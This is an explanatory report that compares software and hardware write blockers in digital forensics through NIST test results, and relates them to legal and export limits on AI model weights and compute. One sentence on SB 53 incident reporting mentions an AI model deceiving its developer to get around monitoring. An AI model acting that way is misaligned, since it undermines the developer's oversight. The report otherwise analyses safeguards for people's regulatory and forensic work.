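# Software and hardware enforcement of write restrictions, and what the comparison implies for limits on AI model weights and compute

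## Write blockers, model weights and the restrictions at issue

A write blocker is a tool that lets a computer read a storage device, such as a hard disk, but stops commands that would change it. Digital forensics investigators, who recover evidence from computers, use one when they copy a seized disk. A write blocker can be a program on the investigator's computer or a separate device connected between the computer and the disk. Practitioners commonly consider the programs less reliable because people set them up wrongly or switch them off.

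Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem. They keep very valuable files that only a few people should be able to alter or copy, and governments want some control over where those files go and how much computing power certain developers can get. Software or separate hardware can enforce these limits too. The subject here is whether forensic experience is any guide to them. The disk comes first because its mechanics are simplest.

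### Why a disk changes when nobody edits it

Plugging a disk into a running computer can change the disk's contents. An operating system such as Windows may write to any disk it finds. It updates the time each file was last opened, creates hidden folders for deleted items, and may complete or undo file operations that were interrupted when the disk last lost power. New data can overwrite the remains of deleted files, which may be the evidence an investigator needs. Examiners vouch for a copy by computing a hash, a short number derived from every bit on the disk, and even a harmless change to a single timestamp produces a different hash.

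The Computer Forensics Tool Testing project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured how much operating systems write to a disk without the user asking. For *A Strategy for Testing Hardware Write Block Devices* (2006), it used a protocol analyser, which captures the commands sent along a disk's cable, to log nine operating systems as they started and shut down. Windows XP Pro issued 967 write commands at startup and 272 at shutdown. A desktop version of Red Hat Linux issued more in total: 763 at startup, 186 at login and 402 at shutdown. FreeBSD issued about 300, and two versions of DOS, the text-based system that preceded Windows, issued none. In a separate recording on three computers, the BIOS (the built-in software that starts a PC before the operating system loads) also issued no write commands.

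These counts cover whole startups and shutdowns. The NIST staff did not measure what happens when someone plugs a second disk into a running machine, so the figure of 967 does not estimate what Windows would do to an evidence disk connected that way. The counts are more relevant to a cruder mistake, switching on a seized computer to look around. One startup and one shutdown of the XP machine produced 1,239 write commands in total.

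### Where the filter sits

A command from an application to a disk passes through the operating system, sometimes the BIOS, then a controller chip, and finally the cable. A write blocker filters commands at some point on that path, and software and hardware write blockers do so at different points.

Lyle and Black, in *Testing BIOS Interrupt 0x13 Based Software Write Blockers*, describe how software write blockers worked under DOS. To use the disk, an application raised interrupt 0x13, a numbered signal that handed control to a BIOS routine, which then commanded the disk controller. When a write blocker started, it saved the address of the BIOS routine and installed its own routine in that place, so every request made through the interrupt reached the blocker first. The blocker passed read requests to the BIOS routine. It did not pass on write requests, but returned to the application and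 reported either success or an error, depending on how the user had configured it.

The blocker therefore ran on the same processor and in the same memory as the programs it was supposed to restrict. Lyle and Black list three consequences: another program can bypass the blocker by writing directly to the hardware ports, a program can disable it on purpose or by accident, and the tool is "easier to use incorrectly" than a hardware device. They also consider software easier to design, install and test. Later operating systems, including Windows XP and Linux, may prevent ordinary programs from accessing the disk through the BIOS and send all disk traffic through a device driver, so a software blocker for those systems has to work inside the operating system.

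A hardware write blocker sits between a computer and a disk, with one cable segment running to each. It can forward a command from the computer, or substitute an equivalent one if the two segments use different protocols. It can also answer the command itself, for instance when the computer asks for the disk's size and the blocker has already stored it. Or it can block the command, in which case it sometimes has to report a false success, because some operating systems lock up when certain commands fail. A program that bypasses the operating system still cannot avoid the blocker, because all commands to the disk travel over the same cable.

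Both kinds of write blocker depend on a correct list of what to stop, which is hard to write. The ATA standard, which governed most PC disks at the time, has room for 256 command codes. Of the 21 write commands that appear somewhere in its first seven versions, only four appear in all seven. Some dangerous commands do not have "write" in their names, such as SECURITY ERASE UNIT, which wipes the disk. The NIST staff therefore replaced the rule "block all write commands" with a broader one, that the device must never transmit a "modifying" operation to the disk. They count a command as modifying if it could cause a change, prepares the way for one, alters the disk's settings, or is undefined in the standard.

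That last item moves the rule close to an allow-list, which permits only what is known to be safe, and away from a block-list, which forbids only what is known to be harmful. Lyle and Black saw software blockers shift the same way over the years, because an allow-list still blocks a write command newly added to the standard. A hardware blocker with an out-of-date block-list would let the new command through, just as a software one would.

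The distinction between software and hardware write blockers also applies to other restrictions. In this report, software enforcement means that a program or setting restricts the computer it runs on. Hardware enforcement means that the restriction comes from a separate device or circuit that the restricted computer cannot reconfigure.

### Model weights and compute

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is stored as a very long list of numbers. During training, software repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the numbers slightly. The finished numbers are the model weights. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs.

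Model weights can be copied like any other file. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's monitoring, or train it further to behave differently. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Developers can't recall stolen copies any more easily. Tampering with the original weights is a different harm, because someone who can alter the weights a company serves to the public can change the model's behaviour for every user at once.

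Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model, and people often count it in arithmetic operations. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take over 3,000 years to reach that total, while a hundred thousand such chips would take about twelve days at full speed. Limits on compute appeal to governments in large part because training on this scale takes warehouses full of specialised hardware, which, unlike a file, has to be physically moved across borders.

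### Who may modify the weights

In the ordinary case, a company imposes this restriction on its own staff. Administrators give only some employees and programs permission to change the stored weights.

SB 53 adds a restriction that a state places on companies. Governor Newsom approved the act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The legislation-tracking site LegiScan still listed it as enacted law in August 2026 (*CA SB53*, 2025). The act requires each "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Large frontier developers are companies that have trained or begun to train a model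 above the 10^26 line and that, with their affiliates, had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous year.

The act lets a developer choose its own practices, but the developer must publish a description of them and follow it. The act contains no list of required safeguards and no preference between software and hardware. The developer may redact the published version to protect trade secrets or its own security, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. The California Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations, including materially false statements about compliance.

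The reporting rules also have a gap. Unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or theft, has its own category of "critical safety incident", but only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. A covert change to the weights that injures nobody would have to be reported only if it fell under another category, such as a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring.

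### Who may export the weights

Here, "export" of weights means copying them out of the systems in which they are meant to stay, even if they never cross a border. An employee who carries the weights home on a drive has exported them in this sense. In trade law, the term means sending something to another country or to a foreign person.

Companies again restrict their staff, and SB 53 covers this case under "transfer", in addition to covering modification. The corresponding EU text is the security part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a July 2025 document meant to help developers comply with the AI Act. Under it, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models undertake to secure the models and the physical infrastructure against unauthorised release, access or theft throughout the model's life. The summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals,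 also covers insider threats and a registry of every device and location that holds unreleased weights. The registry is a modest and sensible requirement, since a company cannot guard copies it has lost track of.

The Code is voluntary. A provider may show by other means that it meets the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But the obligations behind the Code are binding and have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them by requesting information, demanding access to a model or having it recalled.

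The United States has adopted and then rescinded a federal rule on model weights. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, created a control category, numbered 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, the category imposed a worldwide licence requirement for closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. It was part of a larger package, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce. A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, formally rescinds most of the package, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this includes 4E091.

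At the end of 2026, US export law has no category specifically for model weights, but it restricts the transfer of some weights through its rules on chips. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains the licence terms that BIS set in January 2026 for chip sales to China. Under those terms, an exporter whose customer rents out computing power must verify that the customer will not pass weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users.

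The US government has also restricted the models of a single domestic developer, Anthropic. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that a weeks-long ban on the newest versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had ended by 1 July 2026. The American Bazaar's *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) describes the ban as an export restriction and links its end to stronger safeguards.

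### How much compute, and for what

Within a company, limits on compute are mostly a routine way to allocate chips. Managers give each team a quota, and scheduling software enforces it. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code caps the compute a developer may use. The 10^26 threshold in SB 53 only determines which models the act covers.

The enforceable limits are US export controls on chips. They mainly target China, but until recently a Chinese company could get around them by renting computing power abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, now requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

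Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, rates a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 of them. Networked data centres that share their workload count as one, so an operator cannot get under the threshold by splitting a large cluster into small ones on paper. A later change of use also counts. The licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts to show people. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule is interim and open to public comment until 19 January 2027, and its details may change.

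Direct sales to China come under a separate policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, made chips at about the level of Nvidia's H200 eligible for case-by-case approval. The conditions in the Federal Register text cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and require the recipient to screen out unauthorised remote users. The official summary of the November rule mentions no change to this policy.

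States also pressure one another. No known treaty caps a country's AI compute. But the November rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up elsewhere. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a worse standing in the export-control system.

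### From rules to enforcement

None of these rules directly stops anyone from copying a file or running a chip. Export controls rely on licences, customer checks and penalties, and SB 53 relies on a published document. Preventing the act itself requires a technical mechanism, which can be either a setting on the machine that holds the weights or runs the training, or a separate device that the machine cannot reconfigure. Forensic laboratories face the same choice when they block writes to a drive.

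These restrictions differ, though, in whom they guard against. An investigator using a write blocker wants it to work and is mainly guarding against accidental writes, whether by the operating system or by the investigator. A company that locks its weights has to guard against an employee or intruder who wants to defeat the lock. A government that limits compute is restricting the company that owns the machines and holds the administrator passwords.

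Two questions remain. The first is whether software write blockers fail more often than hardware ones, and whether practitioners are right to blame people who switch off a working tool or misconfigure it so that it is inactive, too loose or applied to the wrong disk. The second is whether the findings about disks also apply to software limits on who may change or export a developer's weights and on how much compute a developer may use.

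## Laboratory tests of software and hardware write blockers

The most detailed evidence on whether software write blockers fail more often than hardware ones comes from NIST's Computer Forensics Tool Testing project. Its staff sent each blocker as many different commands as they could generate and recorded which ones got through. If they started a tool incorrectly, they repeated the test, so the results cover product faults but not the operator mistakes that practitioners complain about.

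### Sending every command to a software blocker

NIST's *Software Write Block Tool Specification & Test Plan* (2003) sets three requirements for blockers that run under DOS. A blocker must prevent changes to protected disks, must not stop the user from reading any disk or getting information about it, and must not interfere with unprotected disks.

To make the first requirement testable, NIST staff sorted the commands a program can send to the BIOS into six categories. A blocker must allow commands that read data, request information or perform harmless control operations, such as moving the disk's read head. It must block write commands, configuration commands such as formatting and diagnostics, and a miscellaneous group of obsolete or undefined codes. Lyle and Black admit that configuration commands were a problem, because a command that changes a disk's apparent size can hide part of the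 disk from an examiner, but an examiner may need the same command to reveal a part someone else has hidden.

The test setup places the blocker between two NIST programs, a monitor and a test harness. The monitor replaces the BIOS routine that would normally pass commands to the disk. The tester then starts the blocker, followed by the harness, which issues every command in a chosen category. The monitor counts any command the blocker lets through but does not pass it to the disk, so NIST could safely send commands that would otherwise format or damage the disk. The harness then reads the count, which is zero if the blocker stopped the command. The full plan has 40 test cases, which vary the disks under protection, how the blocker starts and the result it returns for a blocked command.

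The harness checks only whether the command it sent arrived at the monitor, so it would give the wrong result for a blocker that replaced one command with another. Lyle and Black considered this unlikely for tools that simply block or allow commands. They also reviewed their own test programs' code and found that the monitor overwrites memory if the computer has more than five disks, but they never used more than five.

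Windows needed a different harness, because programs there reach a disk through a stack of drivers. NIST tested two Windows blockers, versions of a product called ACES Writeblocker. For these the staff installed one driver that generates test requests and another that catches them and reports them as completed. The National Institute of Justice's *ACES Software Write Block Tool Test Report* (2008) gives the details for the Windows 2000 version. (The institute is the US Justice Department's research agency, and it published many of NIST's test reports.)

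In both setups, NIST's own software intercepts the test commands before they can do harm, so an unchanged disk is weak evidence that the blocker would have protected it.

### Watching both ends of a hardware blocker

The most thorough method in *A Strategy for Testing Hardware Write Block Devices* uses a command generator to send every feasible command code from the computer and a protocol analyser to record what the blocker transmits to the disk. In the individual tests, NIST usually used two analysers, one on each cable segment, to compare what entered the blocker with what left it. The staff also tested ordinary mishaps, such as starting the computer from the protected disk or telling a copying program to write to it.

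Without an analyser, a tester has to look for changes on the disk itself, either by comparing hashes or by using each command to try to write a distinctive message to a known place. This can miss a fault. Suppose a blocker stops every write command up to the fifth version of the ATA standard but passes all later ones. A test disk that supports only the fourth version will ignore the commands that get through, so its hash will not change and the blocker will appear to work.

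Forensic laboratories that check their own equipment often use an even simpler test. They attach a disk through the blocker, try to save a file to it, try to format it, and look for changes. Livelsberger (2012), in *An Alternate Methodology for Validating Hardware Write Block Devices*, calls this method incomplete because an operating system normally uses only one or two of the available write commands. Livelsberger, who worked on the NIST project, extended a software library to send 15 ATA write commands and four from SCSI, another family of disk commands, each to its own location on the disk. Reading those locations afterwards shows which commands the blocker let through.

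### Why "block all write commands" failed as a requirement

NIST's first draft required a hardware blocker to block all write commands. That rule failed because some destructive commands do not have "write" in their names and the set of write commands keeps changing. The first version of the ATA standard included 10 of the 21 write commands in NIST's table. Later versions added the other 11 and dropped 6 of the original 10.

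The second draft replaced "write" with "modifying" but was still based on the assumption that a blocker either passes a command on unchanged or stops it. A blocker between a USB cable and an ATA cable translates commands, so a harmless request could in principle become a harmful one. The final requirement therefore covers the commands a blocker sends, regardless of what it received, if anything.

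The table of write commands also shows how a block-list becomes outdated. A list compiled in 2000 from the fifth and earlier versions of the standard would have covered 11 write commands. The next two versions added ten more. One of these, WRITE DMA EXT, is among the commands a computer needs to access all of a disk larger than 128 gigabytes. As investigators began to receive larger disks, a blocker with the old list would have failed to protect them, even if its code had no bugs and its user made no mistakes.

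An allow-list also goes out of date, but its failures are clearly less harmful when the goal is to protect a disk. In slides for *A Strategy for Testing Hardware Write Block Devices*, Lyle notes that an allow-list blocker cannot use newly introduced read commands, whereas a block-list never prevents reading. An examiner will usually notice when a new read command is blocked and can find another tool. If a blocker lets a new write command through, the examiner may not notice until the hashes disagree, after the evidence has changed.

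The Royal Canadian Mounted Police reached the same conclusion with its DOS blocker, Hard-Disk Write Lock, or HDL. *Disk Drive I/O Commands and Write Blocking* (Lyle, Mead and Rider, 2007) reports that versions 0.4 and 0.5 blocked known write commands and allowed everything else. From version 0.7 the police reversed the rule, because nobody could be sure what some obscure commands did. Version 0.7 also blocked a harmless request for the drive's type, which version 0.8 allowed again.

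### The results in NIST's 2012 booklet

NIST's *Have Your Computer Forensics Tools Been Tested?* (2012) summarises the project's results up to February of that year. It covers nine software blockers and 24 combinations of hardware blocker and connection type. The table follows the booklet, except that the row for HDL 0.4 comes from the original test report and the count of 12 for ACES comes from the report on the Windows 2000 version.

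| Blocker | Date of report | Write commands that got through | Other commands that got through against the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACES Writeblocker, Windows 2000 | January 2008 | 12 of 34, including most SCSI-3 write commands | All vendor-specific and undefined commands |
| ACES Writeblocker, Windows XP | January 2008 | Most SCSI-3 write commands and four internal Windows requests | All vendor-specific and undefined commands |
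| PDBLOCK 1.02 | June 2005 | None | Five configuration commands, some miscellaneous |
| PDBLOCK 2.00 | June 2005 | None | Five configuration commands, all but three miscellaneous |
| PDBLOCK 2.10 | June 2005 | None | All but three miscellaneous |
| HDL 0.4 | August 2004 | Extended Write | Four configuration commands, all miscellaneous |
| HDL 0.5 | August 2004 | None | Four configuration commands, most miscellaneous |
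| HDL 0.7 | August 2004 | None | Two configuration commands |
| HDL 0.8 | February 2004 | None | None |
| 24 hardware combinations | April 2006 to September 2009 | None that would have changed user or operating system data | Not scored in the booklet |

In the table, eight of the nine software blockers let through at least one command that the specification required them to block, and none of the 24 hardware entries records a failure. The details support the practitioners' belief much less strongly than these totals do.

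Five of the eight failures involved no write command. The PDBLOCK tools, made by Digital Intelligence, and HDL 0.5 and 0.7 stopped every write that NIST sent, but they let through diagnostics, drive settings and codes with no current meaning. NIST staff noted in the PDBLOCK entries that these commands do not write to a disk in existing BIOS versions. NIST counted them as failures because a future BIOS might give the same codes a harmful function. It is sensible to require a blocker to stop these commands, but they posed little danger to an investigator who used PDBLOCK in 2005.

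PDBLOCK versions 1.02 and 2.00 also did not list the connected disks, even though the specification required it. This shortcoming may have mattered more in practice, because without the list it is harder to notice that the tool is protecting the wrong disk. Version 2.10 corrected it.

### Software blockers that passed real writes

The most serious case is HDL 0.4, which failed to block a command called Extended Write, according to the original report, the National Institute of Justice's *Test Results for Software Write Block Tools* (2004). Lyle and Black also mention that a "newer command" got through. The booklet lists HDL 0.4 as blocking every write command, but that passage repeats the entry for PDBLOCK 2.10 almost word for word and appears to be a copying error.

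PC makers introduced Extended Write because the older BIOS commands could not reach beyond the first eight gigabytes of a disk. HDL 0.4, which has a 1997 copyright date, predates that change. It blocked every command that its documentation said it would block, but the list was out of date.

How much this mattered depended on which commands forensic programs sent. Lyle and colleagues recorded the BIOS commands that several common programs issued while copying and editing disks. The programs used only ten of the 22 commands in a typical BIOS, and Extended Write was among the most frequent. EnCase 3.22, a widely used forensic program, issued it about 1.28 million times over a few copying jobs and never used the older write command. Those writes presumably went to the disk receiving the copy. But if an examiner had confused the two disks, HDL 0.4 would have let EnCase overwrite the evidence.

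NIST ran one test of HDL 0.4 that compared hashes after the monitor was no longer active, and the disks had not changed. But the test covered only starting and shutting down a DOS computer, and the DOS versions that NIST measured issue no write commands at those moments, so the matching hashes offer little reassurance.

The two ACES tools have a similar gap. The Windows 2000 version failed to stop 12 of 34 write commands. It blocked every write command from SCSI-2, an older version of the SCSI standard, but missed most of the ones SCSI-3 added. It also let through every vendor-specific and undefined command in the test, so it evidently blocked only the commands on a list. According to the booklet, NIST saw no change to any protected disk, but in those tests NIST's own driver was catching the commands.

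Six further test cases provide better evidence in the tool's favour. ACES has two filters, an upper one that handles requests about files and a lower one that handles requests to the physical disk. NIST had sent the 34 write commands directly to the lower filter. In the further cases, the staff ran both filters together and tried to write to a protected disk with ordinary Windows programs and with the forensic programs EnCase and FTK. The tool blocked every attempt. The staff judged that the commands that could pass the lower filter would either reach the upper one first or never come from the software that examiners normally use.

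Three of the nine software blockers let through commands that write, and most of those commands had been added later to an existing set. These failures came from incomplete lists of commands and did not require the user to misconfigure the tool or switch it off.

### What the hardware results leave out

All 24 hardware entries contain nearly the same statement that the device stopped every command that "would have changed user or operating system data" on the disk. This test is narrower than the one the software tools failed, because it leaves out commands that alter the disk's own firmware or settings and undefined codes that might write in the future.

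The original report on one of these devices shows how much the wording matters. The National Institute of Justice's *Test Results for Hardware Write Block Device* (2006) for the FastBloc IDE, a blocker sold by the maker of EnCase, lists commands that the device allowed:

- Download Microcode, which can replace a disk's firmware.
- Format Track, which early ATA versions defined and later ones withdrew.
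- Vendor-specific commands, whose effects the disk's manufacturer has not documented.

NIST staff played down the risks, pointing out that the information needed to rewrite a disk's firmware is specific to each disk model and not generally available. They also wrote, less clearly, that the Format Track command could erase information on an older disk that supports it but could not change the content of user or operating system data. Lyle's 2006 slides list "allowed FORMAT TRACK" among notable blocker behaviours without naming the device, but the description fits the FastBloc.

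The FastBloc is a separate device that works from a block-list. It blocked 27 commands or command variants and passed dozens of codes that the ATA standard leaves undefined. NIST's definition of a modifying command includes undefined commands, so under a literal reading of its requirement, the FastBloc should have failed for the same reason as PDBLOCK. NIST nevertheless recorded that the device had achieved the expected results.

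The MyKey NoWrite, another blocker that NIST tested within weeks of the FastBloc, took the opposite approach. It let through only 11 commands, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Test Results for Hardware Write Block Device* (2006) for that model. It blocked even the computer's request for the disk's identity and answered with values it had stored when it was switched on. As a result, the answer stayed the same after a command had changed how much of the disk was accessible. NIST gave both devices the same favourable summary in its booklet, though the NoWrite was far stricter.

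No single reading of the rule would be entirely fair. Both devices also allow a command that examiners use to reach hidden areas of a disk, and that changes the disk's apparent size until the power goes off. Under NIST's definition, anything that changes how a disk appears to the computer counts as modifying it. Even the MyKey therefore fails on the strictest reading, although its design is about as cautious as a useful blocker can be.

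One hardware blocker clearly failed. Three weeks after the date on the NIST booklet, Livelsberger presented tests of three hardware blockers from three leading manufacturers. With one, a sector of the test disk kept changing. When connected by USB, the device let through a command called WRITE 16, and the data was written to the disk. WRITE 16 is a longer form of the usual write command that can address larger disks, so the fault resembles the one in HDL 0.4.

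Livelsberger was not alarmed, because every operating system he had tested used the shorter WRITE 10 command, which the device did block. The device's firmware dated from 2008, and the manufacturer had since fixed the fault. Many blockers also present the disk to the computer as read-only, and modern operating systems are designed to avoid writing to such disks, though older versions of Linux are not. These are good reasons to think that few examiners ever lost evidence because of this fault. NIST staff gave much the same reasons for not worrying about ACES.

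### Why the two sets of results are not comparable

The results, eight failures out of nine for software and none out of 24 for hardware, cannot serve as failure rates. Part of the difference comes from scoring the two by different standards. If only commands that write are counted, the software failures fall from eight to three. Under the software standard, at least one hardware device, the FastBloc, would also have failed. Others might have too, but the booklet does not list which unusual commands each device allowed.

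The products also differ in kind and age. Seven of the nine software blockers work under DOS and filter BIOS commands, and the other two are for Windows 2000 and XP. The hardware blockers filter ATA, SCSI, USB or FireWire traffic, and 21 of the 24 entries describe a USB or FireWire connection. The software reports date from 2004 to 2008 and the hardware reports from 2006 to 2009, but the oldest software is from 1997. By the time NIST published its results for HDL 0.4, the police had released the version that passed every test.

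The entries are also not independent. The nine software tools are successive versions or variants of three products, so one early design decision by the Canadian police accounts for several failures. The 24 hardware entries come from 15 devices by six manufacturers, and nine of those devices appear twice because NIST tested them with two types of cable. Neither group is a random sample of the blockers in use.

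The case against software is even weaker if we count only the newest version of each product. HDL 0.8 blocked everything it was required to block, PDBLOCK 2.10 blocked every write command, and ACES blocked every write that real programs attempted. Lyle and Black tested seven of the nine tools and called them "useful and reliable".

However, the tests favor software blockers in one respect. The harness for DOS tools sends its commands through the BIOS interrupt that the blocker guards, and does not test routes that bypass the interrupt, such as the hardware ports. Tests of hardware blockers have no such gap, because every route to the disk runs through the cable where the blocker sits. The laboratory comparison therefore omits the best technical argument for hardware. It also omits deliberate attempts to disable either kind of blocker.

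Other published tests do not settle the matter. Craiger and colleagues ran about 250 tests, but only on hardware blockers, so their results offer no comparison with software. Recent NIST results are patchy. Since late 2017, NIST has offered its write-blocker tests as a package that other laboratories can run. The Department of Homeland Security's *Test Results for Hardware Write Block Device* (2018) used that package on a Tableau blocker whose firmware was more than five years old. After a February 2026 update, NIST's *Hardware Write Block* (2017), the web page that lists the hardware reports, carried a notice that some were unavailable while staff converted them to an accessible format.

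Hardware blockers appear to have done somewhat better at stopping real writes in these tests, though nobody can properly estimate by how much. The evidence for allow-lists is firmer. HDL improved when its developers changed the rule but kept it in software, and the FastBloc passed undefined commands even though it was a separate device.

### Disks that change without a command

Every test described so far depends on the assumption that a disk changes only when a computer sends it a command. That was reasonable for magnetic disks but is less safe for solid-state drives, which store data in flash memory. Flash has to be erased before it can hold new data, and erasing is slow, so the drive's firmware may clear areas it treats as unused before they are needed, a process called garbage collection. Those areas may contain deleted files that an investigator hopes to recover.

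Bell and Boddington reported in 2010 that a solid-state drive could erase deleted data once it had power, without a command from the computer. Neither software nor hardware write blockers can prevent this, because both work by filtering the computer's commands. An examiner could therefore hash the same drive twice through a flawless blocker and get different results.

The effect does not seem to be universal. Bonetti and colleagues looked for it in 2013 in drives from three manufacturers and did not find it. Their result does not refute the original observation, because garbage collection depends on the firmware, which differs between models and can change with an update. An examiner therefore cannot assume either behaviour without testing the same model.

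## Human error with software and hardware locks

Surprisingly little evidence supports the practitioners' belief that people make more mistakes with software blockers. NIST's laboratory results can't support it because they leave out operator mistakes.

### Lyle and Black's argument

In their 2005 paper, Lyle and Black list three drawbacks of software blockers: they can be used incorrectly, bypassed, or disabled. Only incorrect use concerns the operator, and Lyle and Black give no figures or example to support it. Even an operator who made no mistakes would face the other two, though Lyle and Black make an exception to the bypassing drawback for a blocker that runs at the lowest level of a secure operating system.

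Lyle and Black's test results contain an example. The user of a DOS blocker had to type a command naming the disks to protect. With some of these commands, PDBLOCK 2.10 did not give a fifth disk the protection the user had asked for. Lyle and Black do not count this as a fault, because one line in the manual may imply that the tool supports at most four disks. An examiner who missed that line could easily have thought the fifth disk was protected. A hardware blocker needs no such command, since it protects whatever disk is on its cable.

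On the other hand, Lyle and Black point out that a software blocker does not require the user to open the computer's case. Attaching a separate device to an internal disk takes several manual steps, and people can get those wrong too.

### Mistakes by NIST's own testers

The same paper's account of the tests provides better evidence. NIST staff expected to make mistakes. They wrote scripts to start the programs in the right order and save each test's output under the right name, but they still had to repeat some tests.

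One tester misunderstood the settings that a test required. The tool stopped during another set of tests because they named a fifth disk, which it did not accept. The scripts sent most of the output to files, so the tester did not see that the runs were invalid until a review "much later". In other tests, a disk's hash after the test did not match its hash before it. Lyle and Black think an operator had most likely started the computer from a disk between tests.

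These people knew the tools better than almost any examiner would and had scripts to help them, so their mistakes are good evidence that software blockers are easy to misuse. The unnoticed fifth disk is the most worrying mistake, because an examiner who missed a similar failure in real work might then copy an unprotected disk.

Hardware may not have prevented the mistakes. A hardware blocker left on the cable would probably have protected the disk whose hash changed, because it works without anyone starting a program. But if the operator had unplugged the blocker between tests, the disk would still have changed. Lyle and Black do not say how many tests the staff repeated, so their account gives no error rate for software blockers. They tested only software blockers, so they have no data on errors with hardware.

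### The missing measurements

Testing the practitioners' belief properly would require giving both kinds of blocker to comparable examiners and counting how often each kind left a disk unprotected. A search found no such study, so the belief rests on reasoning and experience. That may be enough for a laboratory deciding what to buy, but it doesn't show how large the difference is.

The existing research mostly tests tools. *Experimental Study of the Validity and Reliability of Digital Forensics Tools*, by Craiger, Dorn and colleagues, surveyed about 50 police examiners, but asked which tools they used, which systems they encountered and which tasks they performed. The paper offers only anecdotal evidence of examiners' shortcomings. It says that, as of 2010, examiners did not test their tools thoroughly before using them, more from lack of training than from laziness, and that many examiners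 in local forces were police officers who had learned forensics later. If this is right, it is a problem for both software and hardware blockers, because an examiner who never tests a blocker will not discover a faulty device any sooner than a wrong setting.

Other claims are based on experience, without figures. *Even 5 More Bloopers of a Digital Forensic Investigator (Part 3)*, an article for police investigators, lists failing to use a write blocker among the most common mistakes. An examiner in a hurry can plug a disk straight into a computer without the hardware blocker, which leaves the disk as unprotected as if they had forgotten to start a software blocker.

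NIST's *Digital Investigation Techniques* (2022), a review of the scientific basis of digital forensics, concludes that write blocking is effective but that "implementation and usage are critical". It calls for more research into the kinds of mistakes examiners make when they interpret a tool's results, and for better analysis of whether digital evidence has led to wrong conclusions. By 2022, NIST had been publishing test reports on forensic tools for twenty years.

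Forensic researchers have good reason to be wary of error rates. In *Digital Investigation Techniques*, a draft of the same review, Lyle, Guttman and colleagues (2022) distinguish random errors from systematic ones. A badly written program might compute the wrong hash for every file whose name begins with a dollar sign and for no others. Its measured error rate would then depend mostly on how many such files the tester included. The researchers conclude that an error rate is useful only where errors are random.

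The objection to quoting a failure rate is sound for a blocker's code but weaker for operators' mistakes. Forgetting to start a program is close to a random error, so researchers could sensibly count how often it happens. Misreading an unclear manual is only partly random, because many users may misread the same line in the same way. A good study would have to record what went wrong each time as well as the total number of errors.

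### Hardware blockers that surprised their users

People can misconfigure hardware blockers too. NIST gives the example of blockers built on the same hardware as a bridge, which connects a disk to a different type of cable without blocking writes. If someone updating such a blocker loads the bridge's firmware by mistake, the device stops protecting disks, and the examiner may see no difference. NIST does not say how often this happens, but uses the example to argue that laboratories should retest their tools after every update.

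A small 2025 test by the security company SEC Consult, described in *Forensics gone wrong*, found other problems. The company tried four hardware blockers while preparing for investigations of computer break-ins. The Logicube Portable and a Tableau USB model worked as expected, but two models sold under the WiebeTech brand did not.

The WiebeTech USB 3.1 had a more serious problem. When the testers used it with a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one), the blocker failed completely, passing writes through and corrupting the data on the attached device. The manufacturer permits use only with physical machines, so this was a user error, just as a wrong setting in a software blocker would be. SEC Consult nevertheless call the behaviour unexpected for forensic investigators, which is reasonable, since few people would guess that a separate device depends on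 whether the computer using it is physical or virtual. The blocker also needs a special driver on the computer, which many others do not. According to NIST, developers have made special software blockers for virtual machines.

The second problem also occurred on physical machines. The testers put a text file on a USB stick, computed the file's hash, and reconnected the stick through the blocker. They could then edit and save the file without an error message, and its hash changed. When they unplugged the stick and connected it again, the original file and hash were back. The blocker had stored the changes in temporary memory and shown them to the computer as if they were on the stick. The WiebeTech Forensic Ultradock, which handles internal disks, also stored writes this way, though it had no trouble with virtual machines.

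Storing writes in the blocker's temporary memory protects the evidence, and SEC Consult does not call it incorrect. But it can mislead an examiner who hashes the whole disk before and after an investigation. If Windows writes anything on its own in between, the blocker will store it, and the hashes will differ even though the disk is unchanged. An examiner who does not know about the temporary memory might conclude that the evidence is spoiled, or struggle to persuade a court that it is not.

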